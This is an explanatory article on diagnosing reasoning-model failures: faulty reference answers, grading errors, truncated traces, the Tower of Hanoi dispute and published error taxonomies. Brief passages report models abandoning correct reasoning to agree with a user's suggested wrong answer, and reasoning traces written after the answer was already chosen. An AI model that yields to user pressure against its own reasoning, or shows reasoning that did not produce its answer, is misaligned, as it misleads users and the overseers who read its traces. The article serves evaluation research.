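# Classifying failures where a reasoning model's steps look sound but its answer is wrong

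## How can the steps look sound when the answer is wrong?

A reasoning model is a language model (a system that generates text one word or word fragment at a time) trained to write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers followed. The reasoning a model writes for one problem is its trace, which consists of steps. The final answer is the one the model submits at the end. Answers that appear earlier in the trace do not count as final, even if they are right.

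Researchers define a step by convention. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked models to number their steps, perform one logical operation in each and put the final answer in a box. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, took traces as the models wrote them and split them at every blank line. Outsiders often cannot see the full reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users of models such as o3 get only a summary of it. Anthropic hides the reasoning text of Claude 5 and later models unless a developer asks for a summary. A numbered solution that a model writes on request may therefore differ from the hidden reasoning that came before it.

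Graders usually check only the final answer, comparing it with a reference answer they treat as correct. Even this takes some judgement. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, accepted algebraically equivalent forms but not answers that matched only because they were rounded too coarsely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prominent published training recipes also mainly reward outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1-Zero model with rules that scored the correctness of the answer and the format of the output, but not the content of the reasoning. Such training favours text that helps to produce right answers, even if the text is not a correct derivation of them.

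### Four combinations of trace and answer

Whether the final answer is right and whether the trace is sound are thus separate questions. Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 solutions that three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote for 79 hard physics questions. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was right and identified the first false step, meaning the earliest step that commits to a false claim, even if that claim didn't affect the final answer.

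| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

In most of the 24 faulty traces with right answers, the model repaired the slip, the slip concerned something the question had not asked about, or the slip did not affect the answer. In two, the model was right by luck. One of those two questions asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the frequency falls because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency happens to fall too. Puduppully and colleagues also found right answers with invalid traces in small models that they had trained on synthetic arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check every step. On the hardest puzzles, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with an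 invalid trace.

In the physics collection, every trace with a wrong answer contained at least one false step. This is partly a matter of definition. The prompt made the answer part of the last numbered step, so a model that reasoned correctly and then wrote down the wrong answer would have made a false step. The people and models who labelled the traces also had the reference answer, so they knew when to look for an error.

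An automatic checker without that knowledge passes more faulty traces. On puzzles of 20 operations, the main model that Puduppully and colleagues tested got 686 of 4,096 wrong, and the checker passed 132 of those traces as valid. It checks that each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right, but it doesn't check how the step combines the quantities. In 124 of the 132 traces, the last step used the right quantities but paired them wrongly.

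### The ticket problem

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A ticket costs 60 after a 25% discount. What was the original price? Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. The ticket costs 60 after a 25% discount, so 60 is 75% of the original price.
2. The original price is 60 / 0.75 = 80.
3. Check: the discount was 25% of 60, which is 15.
4. Adding the discount back gives 60 + 15 = 75.
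5. The original price was 75.

The right answer is 80, which the trace reaches at step 2. Every calculation is correct: 60 divided by 0.75 is 80, a quarter of 60 is 15, and 60 plus 15 is 75. But the seller took the discount off the original price, so the discount was 20. The check uses a quarter of the sale price instead, which leads the trace to reject a correct result.

Step 3 is the first false step. It is also the root-cause step, which is the earliest step whose correction lets the rest of the trace reach the correct answer. If step 3 used a quarter of 80 instead of a quarter of 60, step 4 would become 60 + 20 = 80. The first false step is not always the root-cause step, since a trace can contain an early false claim that doesn't affect the final answer. The example also shows answer loss, in which the correct answer appears at some point in a run but the run ends with a wrong one.

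The slip is easy to miss because the faulty figure is close to the true one when the discount is small. If the sale price is S and the discount is d, the original price is S / (1 − d), but the faulty check gives S × (1 + d), which is 1 − d² times the true price. At a 25% discount, the result is about 6% too low. At 5%, it is only 0.25% too low, and a reader checking whether it is plausible would not notice the error.

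Puduppully and colleagues print a closely related example. The puzzle asks for the number of bones in an anteater enclosure with 2 geckos of 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles of 0 bones each and 1 lizard of 8 bones, all arbitrary numbers. The correct sum is 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20. The model instead multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the number of lizards by a crocodile's bones, which gives 68. The puzzles use arithmetic modulo 23, so 68 becomes 22, and the model gave that as its answer. Every equation in the trace is correct under those rules, and the checker passed it.

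### What must have given way

Strictly speaking, a sound argument cannot end in a wrong answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes Descartes's description of deduction as inferring something "as following necessarily from some other propositions" known with certainty. If the premises are true of the problem as posed, each step follows from what precedes it, and the steps lead to the answer the model submits, then that answer is right. So when a grader marks the answer wrong, either one of these conditions has failed or the grader is mistaken.

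Seven possibilities cover most of the ground. The list is an organising device, not a published taxonomy. Published ones exist, such as the scheme of Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, and they draw their lines elsewhere. Each possibility has a version in the ticket problem:

- A false step reads as true. This is the trace above, with its discount of 15.
- The trace misreads the problem or starts from a false premise. It treats 60 as the price before the discount, takes off a quarter and submits 45.
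- The trace omits a case. Had the question said that the discount was either 25% or 40%, and asked for the highest possible original price, a trace that worked out only the 25% case would submit 80 and miss 100.
- The model replaces its conclusion before submission. The steps end at 80 and the answer line reads 75, with nothing in between to explain the change.
- The trace breaks off. The model reaches a limit on the length of its output before it has stated any answer.
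- The reference answer is faulty. The model submits 80, and the answer key has 75.
- The trace did not produce the answer. The model had in effect settled on 75 beforehand, and the steps came afterwards.

These possibilities can overlap. One could describe the ticket trace as a replaced conclusion, since 75 replaces 80, but the trace includes a false reason for the change. The last possibility differs from the others because it concerns what caused the answer, not whether the argument holds. Steps written after the answer was chosen would still guarantee that it was correct if they were true, valid and led to it, so a wrong answer of this kind must also involve one of the other breaks.

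False steps are easy to miss partly because most of the steps around them look sound. Zhu and colleagues examined a small model's (1.5 billion parameters) traces on competition mathematics, using a stronger model, with human verification, to judge each segment. They found that 43.5% of the failed traces contained exactly one invalid segment. Over 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning occurred in the first 30% of a trace. The model typically continued at length after the shift, and each segment was plausible given the mistaken one before it. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the previous one will therefore accept most of such a trace.

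The form of an argument is some evidence of its quality, though not proof. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores arguments by labeling each sentence's function (claim, evidence, qualification and so on) and rewarding well-formed sequences of these functions, without using a reference answer or checking whether claims are true. Across 39 benchmarks and seven models, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, which is strong but still allows for many well-formed arguments with wrong conclusions.

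A misread problem is harder to catch from the steps alone, because everything after the misreading may be correct. In an example Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a body is released from height R, but the trace uses 2R throughout. A reader has to go back to the question to see the error. When a trace omits a case, every statement in it can be true, and the only mistake can be the unstated assumption that no other cases exist. Yeadon and colleagues' annotation rules also did not count a missing derivation or an unsupported but plausible assertion as an error merely because its justification was incomplete.

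The replaced conclusion is well documented, though it sounds the least likely of the seven. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models chains of logical operations, some under invented names, and defined each operation. On 450 chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, made 31 errors. In all 31, it worked through every operation correctly, arrived at "True", and then answered "False". When the researchers showed these traces to the same model in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed, it gave the right value all 31 times.

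Pressure from a user can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines multiple-choice cases where the user suggested a wrong answer and the model reached the correct one in its trace but then gave a different letter. In about 84% of those cases, the model's probabilities still favoured the correct letter just before it answered.

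The cause may also lie outside the argument. The reference answer may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 reference answers and judged 16 to be incorrect or physically defective. Or the model may have written the steps after its answer had already settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports many such steps.

### Different causes, different repairs

These cases can all produce the same wrong answer. A submitted 75 could come from the wrong base, from a slip between the last step and the answer line, or from a guess. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that accuracy gives little help in debugging, since very different processes can lead to the same output. Identifying the cause matters because a repair that works for one can be useless for another.

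Rao and colleagues give two examples from the same set of tasks. The older model GPT-4o scored 44% on one of the renamed operations when its output was limited to 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The limit was cutting its traces short, and the logic was not at fault. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%. More room would not have helped Claude Sonnet 4 with the replaced conclusions, since those traces were already complete. A prompt that made the model look up and state the result of each operation in turn did help. In a separate run of 300 problems, it reduced the errors from 34 to none.

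Trying again sometimes fixes the failure. Zhu and colleagues had the model continue several times from the last valid segment of each failed trace. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model had been able to solve the problem from that point but had gone wrong afterwards. In the other cases, every sampled continuation failed, so trying again looks less promising, at least with that small model and that number of attempts. If the reference answer is wrong, the fix is to correct the answer key, because further training against it would push the model towards the error.

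Telling the model to check its work is one of the most common remedies, but it would not have helped in the ticket trace, where checking led the model to abandon the correct answer. A useful check would have applied the discount to the proposed price. A quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, whereas a quarter of 75 is 18.75, which leaves 56.25.

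## Is the answer really wrong?

A mark of "wrong" is evidence about a model's reasoning only if several other things have worked. The question must have one answer, and the reference answer must be correct. The model must have enough room to finish. The grading program must find the final answer in the output and recognise it if it matches the reference. If any of these fails, an investigator may search the trace for a mistake that isn't there. The search may even seem to succeed, since Yeadon and colleagues found that judges who wrongly believe an answer is false often claim to find a faulty step in a sound trace.

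### The reference answer and the question

Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 reference answers and judged 16 of them, about one in six, to be faulty. The questions all have exact answers and come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for leading models. Of the 79 questions in the final collection, 14 needed a corrected reference answer, so a model that answered all 79 correctly would have scored 82% against the original key.

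They also dropped 11 questions while labelling the traces. Some were physically inconsistent, and three described imaginary universes too loosely to fix a unique answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part in each loading cycle to the number of cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. With an exponent of −0.1, which is typical for metals, this changes the permitted stress by about a quarter. An exact-match grader would reject an answer based on 10⁶, even if the reasoning is sound.

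In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks and had physicists examine the 250 answers that graders had rejected.

| Benchmark | Rejected | Faulty question or reference | Right answer, grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
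| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Some of the faults are obvious on inspection. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which cannot be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. Another asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor a speed. Other faults take a specialist to spot. One question in a fifth benchmark, CritPt, is about the energy of a magnetic model but does not say which of two common spin conventions applies. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

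The count of 12 model errors understates how often the model was wrong. On the first two benchmarks, a question entered the audit only if the model failed every one of up to five attempts. This rule makes faulty questions more likely to be included, because a faulty reference answer causes a right answer to be marked wrong every time, while a model that errs only occasionally will usually succeed at least once. When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model still failed about 21% of single attempts at the remaining 116.

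The labels also involve judgement. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those, one blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the grader, so they agreed that the model was not at fault. In the other 22 (11% of the 196), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The two audits of Humanity's Last Exam also found different rates of faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of the 202 questions they tested (43%), while Yeadon and colleagues found 16 bad references and dropped 11 questions, which makes at most 27 of 99 (27%). The samples differ (the larger one includes multiple-choice questions), but reviewers probably also disagree about when a hard question counts as underspecified.

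Faulty reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose a share *r* of reference answers is faulty, a model is right with probability *a*, and no wrong answer matches a faulty reference. The share of answers marked wrong that are actually right is then *ra* / (*ra* + 1 − *a*). If *r* is 16%, this share is about 14% for a model that is right half the time and about 75% for one that is right 95% of the time.

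*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and software tools, at first seemed to have failed several of them. The experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, leaving it with one failure in 50. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the answer key now allows for the choices the models made.

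However, rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution, because its answer then counts as right.

### Recognising a right answer

Even when the question and answer key are sound, a grader can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the reference. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18, after multiplying the top and bottom by √6. The benchmark's scoring program, which measures how many edits separate two expressions, scored the answer zero.

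This kind of error can change a score substantially. An outside organisation had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on the 70 problems of CritPt. Ansari and colleagues obtained 82.6% on 56 of those problems before changing any of the wording, using their own experts' solutions and a language model as grader. The two figures cover different sets of problems, but Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the grading.

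Where an answer was a symbolic expression, Chandra and colleagues supplied numerical values for its quantities and asked for a number, so that they would not have to compare formulas. They decided against using a language model as the grader because it would have been another source of error.

A grader can also be too generous when a response contains everything needed for the right answer but gives a wrong one. On one question, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model gave the sum of their reciprocals.

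### Traces cut short

A model that reaches its output limit before finishing can appear to have answered wrongly. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested three fairly small models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B, on 15 competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 45 attempts. Each then checked the other two models' solutions, for a total of 90 cross-checks.

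Rathva attributes eight of 11 errors to the token limit, which cut off traces that were following a correct approach. On one problem, two models ran out of tokens one step before the answer. The extraction program took an intermediate number from the unfinished text as the final answer and recorded a confidence of 1.0. Two more of the 11 were genuine errors that models shared. On one of those problems, all three models made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756.

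The evidence for a third kind of failure is a single case from a separate experiment. QwQ's trace on one problem had been cut off at the 4,096-token limit, and the extraction program had recorded 16,777,192 as its answer. When Rathva doubled the limit, QwQ finished with 505 tokens to spare. It considered 34, correctly showed that 34 does not satisfy the problem, and submitted 34 anyway. The right answer is 797. The first failure had looked like a lack of tokens, but QwQ still failed, in a different way, when it had enough to finish. With the same doubled limit, the DeepSeek model rejected its candidate when the check failed.

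A majority vote among the three models corrected no errors and turned one right answer into a wrong one. None of the 90 cross-checks recovered a right answer either. On one problem, all three models had correctly found 116, but the checks marked all three solutions wrong. In another case, the DeepSeek model checked the solution against a different problem that it had made up.

The sample is too small to show how common each kind of error is. Rathva gives 95% confidence intervals of 48% to 91% for the share of errors due to the limit and 2% to 52% for the share due to common mistakes. The standard exact method for small samples gives the same range for common mistakes but a wider one, 39% to 94%, for the limit. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the errors as independent and the models tended to fail on the same problems.

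The counts are also hard to reconcile. The models got four, three and four problems right, so 34 of the 45 attempts were wrong, and the "11 errors" must count something other than attempts. Rathva also reports that 11 of the 12 runs that ended naturally were right. That leaves only one wrong answer, yet all three models reportedly finished the problem where they answered 196. Still, the study shows that a tight limit can account for many apparent reasoning errors. The software that runs a model normally records whether generation ended naturally or hit the limit, so an investigator can check this without extra work.

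Higher output limits make this less common but don't prevent it. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and never gave a valid answer. It solved the same problem in the other part of the study, where it had no web access.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, set off a public argument in June 2025 about whether a set of failures was the fault of the models or the test. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Models such as Claude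 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks but almost always failed with about eight or more. Close to that point they also began to write less reasoning, although most runs were far below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them at about 10 tokens per move would take about 330,000 tokens. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.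 In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test counted every such case as a failure.

Both sides then revised their papers. Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. Lawsen corrected his estimate of the tokens needed, moving the limit to 12 or 13 disks, and accepted that most models failed well before that. He now attributed the failures to models stopping early because they misjudge how much room they have for output.

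That explanation does not fit where the lists go wrong. A model that merely stops early should leave a correct but incomplete list. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication at the Spanish National Research Council, supported each side on a different puzzle. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single reply was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

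A small, steady error rate explains much of the Hanoi result. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, it will solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its accuracy falls to nearly zero although it is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues saw the same collapse when they reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, but a model can still make mistakes without randomness.

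In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how important it is to catch those mistakes. They solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by asking for one move per call. For each move, they sampled answers until one led all others by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of finishing 20 disks without an error, and a lead of four about 99%.

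However, voting works only if the mistakes are scattered. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the solution method and had them carry it out one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate was low at every step. In Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most steps right but failed more than half the time on a few particular steps in the larger puzzles. The difficult steps differed from model to model. On such steps, more votes only confirm the wrong move, but having the models work out several moves ahead often corrected it.

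The original failures therefore need different labels. River Crossing with six or more pairs was a faulty question. Output limits explain the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles but not those at eight disks, where the models mostly seem to have made mistakes carrying out a method they could state. The remaining dispute is whether such mistakes count as a failure of reasoning. Lawsen compares writing out the moves to typing. Shojaee and colleagues regard following a procedure reliably as part of reasoning, and found that supplying the procedure in the prompt did not help. The label "makes occasional mistakes in long procedures" is more useful to an investigator because it suggests a repair.

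### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and only failures that pass the first five need a diagnosis of the reasoning.

1. Find out why the model stopped. If it hit a limit, ignore any answer the extraction program found and rerun the problem with more room.
2. Read the end of the output. Make sure the recorded answer is the one the model submitted, then put numbers into it and into the reference answer to see whether they agree.
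3. Read the question without its solution. Check that it can be solved, and that no unstated convention or equally standard assumption would change the answer.
4. Work out an approach before opening the reference solution, as Ansari and colleagues asked their reviewers to do for two benchmarks. Then check the reference, including its sign, units and simple special cases.
5. If the model still seems to be at fault, ask a second expert, and record the case as undecided if the two cannot agree.
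6. Put a sample of answers marked "right" through the same checks, since a wrong answer can match a wrong reference.

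## What kinds of failure do the taxonomies distinguish?

If a failure remains after those checks, an investigator can try to classify it. A failure taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting failed traces or faulty steps. Researchers have published many taxonomies, which variously sort by the content of the error, the truth of each premise and conclusion, the type of reasoning, or the demands of one particular task. Two people using different taxonomies can therefore give the same trace different labels and both be right.

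### The content of the error

The most familiar categories are based on which part of the work went wrong. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) sorts mathematical errors into eight categories. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) uses five, and the two lists mostly match.

| Yari and Koto | Barua and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt misinterpretation | Problem comprehension | Finds the area when the question asks for the perimeter |
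| Modelling error | – | Sets up the wrong equation |
| Conceptual error | Conceptual | Uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference |
| Reasoning error | Reasoning | Knows "if A then B" and concludes "if B then A" |
| Calculation error | Calculation | Multiplies 3 by 7 and gets 22 |
| Constraint error | – | Keeps a negative solution for a length |
| Format error | Output generation | Leaves out the required box around the answer |
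| Other | – | |

Yari and Koto used the categories to see how AMIR-GRPO, a training method, changed a model's mistakes. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each problem from a set of 2023 American competition questions 16 times. GPT-5 proposed a label for the first erroneous step of each failed attempt, and the researchers audited the labels by hand. They define that step as the earliest point where the reasoning "irreversibly departs from a valid solution". Mistakes that the model later corrects don't count, so the labeled step can come after the first false one.

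Barua and colleagues studied how errors change when a model reasons in a language other than English. They collected a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers to competition problems in nine languages, 100 for each language and setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each answer a single label for its most critical mistake. When the model read the problem in another language but reasoned in English, 47.6% of the errors were reasoning errors and 0.7% were output errors. When it also reasoned in the other language, the share of reasoning errors fell to 34.4% and the share of output errors rose to 11.3%. Many of the output errors were endless repetition.

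Reasoning errors were a smaller share of the model's failures in those languages, but the model also failed more often, as its average accuracy fell from 52.6% to 24.2%. By a rough calculation that leaves out traces in the wrong language, reasoning errors rose slightly, from about 23 to about 25 per 100 attempts. Such shares describe the mix of a model's failures, so comparing two models or settings requires multiplying each share by the corresponding failure rate.

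### Premises and conclusions

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) classifies each reasoning step by whether its premise is correct and whether its conclusion is correct, regardless of the step's subject. The researchers altered 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. They then analysed 50 traces that five small open models wrote for the variants, treating each sentence as a step.

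| | Correct conclusion | Incorrect conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct premise | Logically sound step | Deductive failure |
| Incorrect premise | Fortuitous correctness | Compounded failure |

A fifth category, the declarative statement, covers sentences that only restate a clue or an earlier result. Depending on the model, 46% to 51% of steps were sound, roughly 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures, and fewer than 6% were correct by luck.

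A second layer of labels identifies what was wrong with the premise or the conclusion. A premise may distort a clue, rest on an unsupported assumption or carry over a mistake from an earlier step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this last fault a cascading error. The label is useful because a trace with six faulty steps may contain only one original mistake. A conclusion may be wrong because its premise was, because the model failed to rule out an option, or because of some other fallacy. The premise and conclusion categories can overlap. "Insufficient evidence" is listed as a premise fault, but it applies when the premise is true and too weak to support the conclusion, which could equally be called a deductive failure.

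### Types of reasoning and types of weakness

Song and colleagues' survey sorts published findings about models, not individual traces, by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning may be embodied (about acting in a physical environment), informal (everyday and social judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). Song and colleagues call a failure fundamental if it comes from how models are built and trained and affects many tasks, and application-specific if it belongs to one domain. A robustness failure occurs when small changes to a question, such as rewording it, change how well the model does.

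These types of failure overlap. The survey classes cognitive biases, for example, as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. A single trace is not enough to place a failure on the second axis. The ticket trace is plainly formal reasoning, but someone would have to ask the question again with different wordings and numbers to find out whether its mistake is a robustness failure.

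The same word can also mean different things in different taxonomies. Song and colleagues use "anchoring" to mean that information given early influences the result too much, which a researcher can test by reordering the information. In the taxonomy of cloud-computing failures described next, the word means that a model settles on one hypothesis too soon and neglects the others, which a reader can see in one trace.

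### Failures in one task

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied models that diagnose faults in cloud-computing systems, where a fault in one component can set off alerts in many others. The model received the alerts and information about how the components were connected, and had to give three ranked hypotheses about the fault's location, type and spread. The researchers ran six open models through 48,000 simulated scenarios. At best, the three hypotheses included the correct location and type 36% of the time on the easier of two systems and 9% on the harder one.

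They distinguish 16 failures in three groups:

- **General (7):** fabricated evidence, events in the wrong order, unsupported causal claims, weak evidence, anchoring, invalid inference and internal contradiction.
- **Specific to diagnosis (4):** misreading a metric, blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of its source, blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
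- **Procedural (5):** keeping a belief after contrary evidence, treating an imagined tool result as real, excessive speculation, repetition without progress, and arithmetic errors.

GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the traces and found about five failures in each. Riddell and colleagues then compared how often the model was right with and without each failure. The four failures that best predicted a wrong diagnosis were anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and keeping a belief after contrary evidence. When one of these was present, the model's success rate was at least 15 percentage points lower, and it was at least 45% less likely to be right.

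Two failures, weak evidence and blaming the component that reported the symptom, were associated with *correct* results. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. A run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as having the failure if any of the three showed it. A model that found the fault and added two weak guesses would be marked as both successful and flawed.

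### The ticket trace under three schemes

The ticket trace is an example of how labels can differ without conflicting. In step 3, the model takes the discount from the sale price of 60, and it then abandons the correct answer.

| Scheme | What receives a label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yari and Koto | First erroneous step | Step 3: modelling error |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Every step | Steps 1 and 2: logically sound. Steps 3 and 4: compounded failure. Step 5: declarative statement |
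| Riddell and colleagues | Whole trace | Internal contradiction |

Step 3 is a modelling error because it bases the discount on the wrong price. It is also a compounded failure because its premise (the discount came off 60) and its conclusion (the discount was 15) are both false. Step 4 inherits the 15, which makes it a cascading error, and step 5 only repeats step 4's result. The trace also contradicts itself, because step 1 treats the discount as a quarter of the original price and step 3 treats it as a quarter of the sale price. These labels all describe one mistake. "Calculation error" would be the wrong label, because 25% of 60 is 15.

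The three schemes do not conflict with one another, but readers applying a single scheme can disagree. Another reader of Yari and Koto's list might call step 3 a conceptual error, reasoning that the model misunderstood what a percentage discount is. A third might say that the model misread the question. The definitions do not settle which reader is right.

### How researchers build the categories

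Riddell and colleagues built their taxonomy by open coding, a social research method of reading examples without a fixed list and naming the problems that recur. They started with 30 outputs and drafted definitions. In each of seven further rounds, a person and a model separately labelled 20 new outputs, and the researchers added any new failures and refined the definitions. They made only minor changes in the last round. This method bases the categories on the data, but a rare failure may not appear among 170 examples.

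Categories can also come from research on students. Barua and colleagues' five categories resemble a scheme that the Australian educator Anne Newman developed in the 1970s for children's mistakes on written mathematics problems. Newman's stages are reading the question, understanding it, choosing a method, carrying it out and writing down the answer. An interviewer has the child work through the problem again and records the first stage that fails. Someone labelling a model's trace usually has only the text, so they have to infer what Newman's interviewer could ask the child. Models also fail in ways that children rarely do, such as repeating a sentence until they reach the output limit.

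Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the whole process. ErrorMap is the method and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy they made with it. The method works as follows:

1. Collect answers that a benchmark has marked wrong.
2. Give an analyst model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three right answers from other models.
3. Have the analyst list what a right answer needs, check the wrong answer against each item, and write a short label for the first major error.
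4. Have a model group the labels into at most 25 categories, working in batches of 500 and revising the categories with each batch.
5. Assign every label to one category, then repeat the grouping inside each category to get subdivisions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas from a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. It has 17 categories. The most common was "missing required element" (15.6%), where the answer leaves out something the question asked for, followed by "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%). The order depends heavily on the tasks. On three benchmarks of difficult questions, logical errors made up 35% of failures and computation errors 22%. The categories also depend on the sample and the model. When they repeated the process with half as much data and a different model, they recovered about half of the original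 categories, including eight of the ten most common.

None of the 17 categories covers a faulty question or reference answer. The analyst may leave its diagnosis blank if it finds no error, but it has already been told that the answer was marked wrong. The same information made Yeadon and colleagues' judges more willing to fault a sound trace. Neither Yari and Koto nor Barua and colleagues include a category for faulty questions, so any that go undetected will count as errors by the model.

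### Do people agree on the labels?

Yeadon and colleagues tested agreement between annotators in a pilot for their physics study. Pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct, 0.859 on whether the solution contained an error, and only 0.434 on which step was the first false one. Annotators also labelled the type of error, but 74.5% of 98 judgements fell into just two categories. The researchers dropped this field, which did little to show how the cases differed.

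Other studies report much better figures, but they tested different things.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Two authors independently reviewed 30 traces that GPT-5 had already labelled | Cohen's kappa of 0.92 |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | A model chose between the assigned category and a random other one | 92% chose the assigned category |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Three people labelled steps using written guidelines | 89% to 93% agreement between pairs |
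| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | GPT-4o labelled steps that people had labelled | 71% agreement |

A Cohen's kappa of 0.92 is very high agreement, even after correcting for chance. But Riddell and colleagues' reviewers started from labels that GPT-5 had already proposed, with its explanations and evidence. Agreeing that a proposed label is reasonable is much easier than finding the failure unaided, so the figure does not show that two people working without those proposals would pick the same five failures out of 16.

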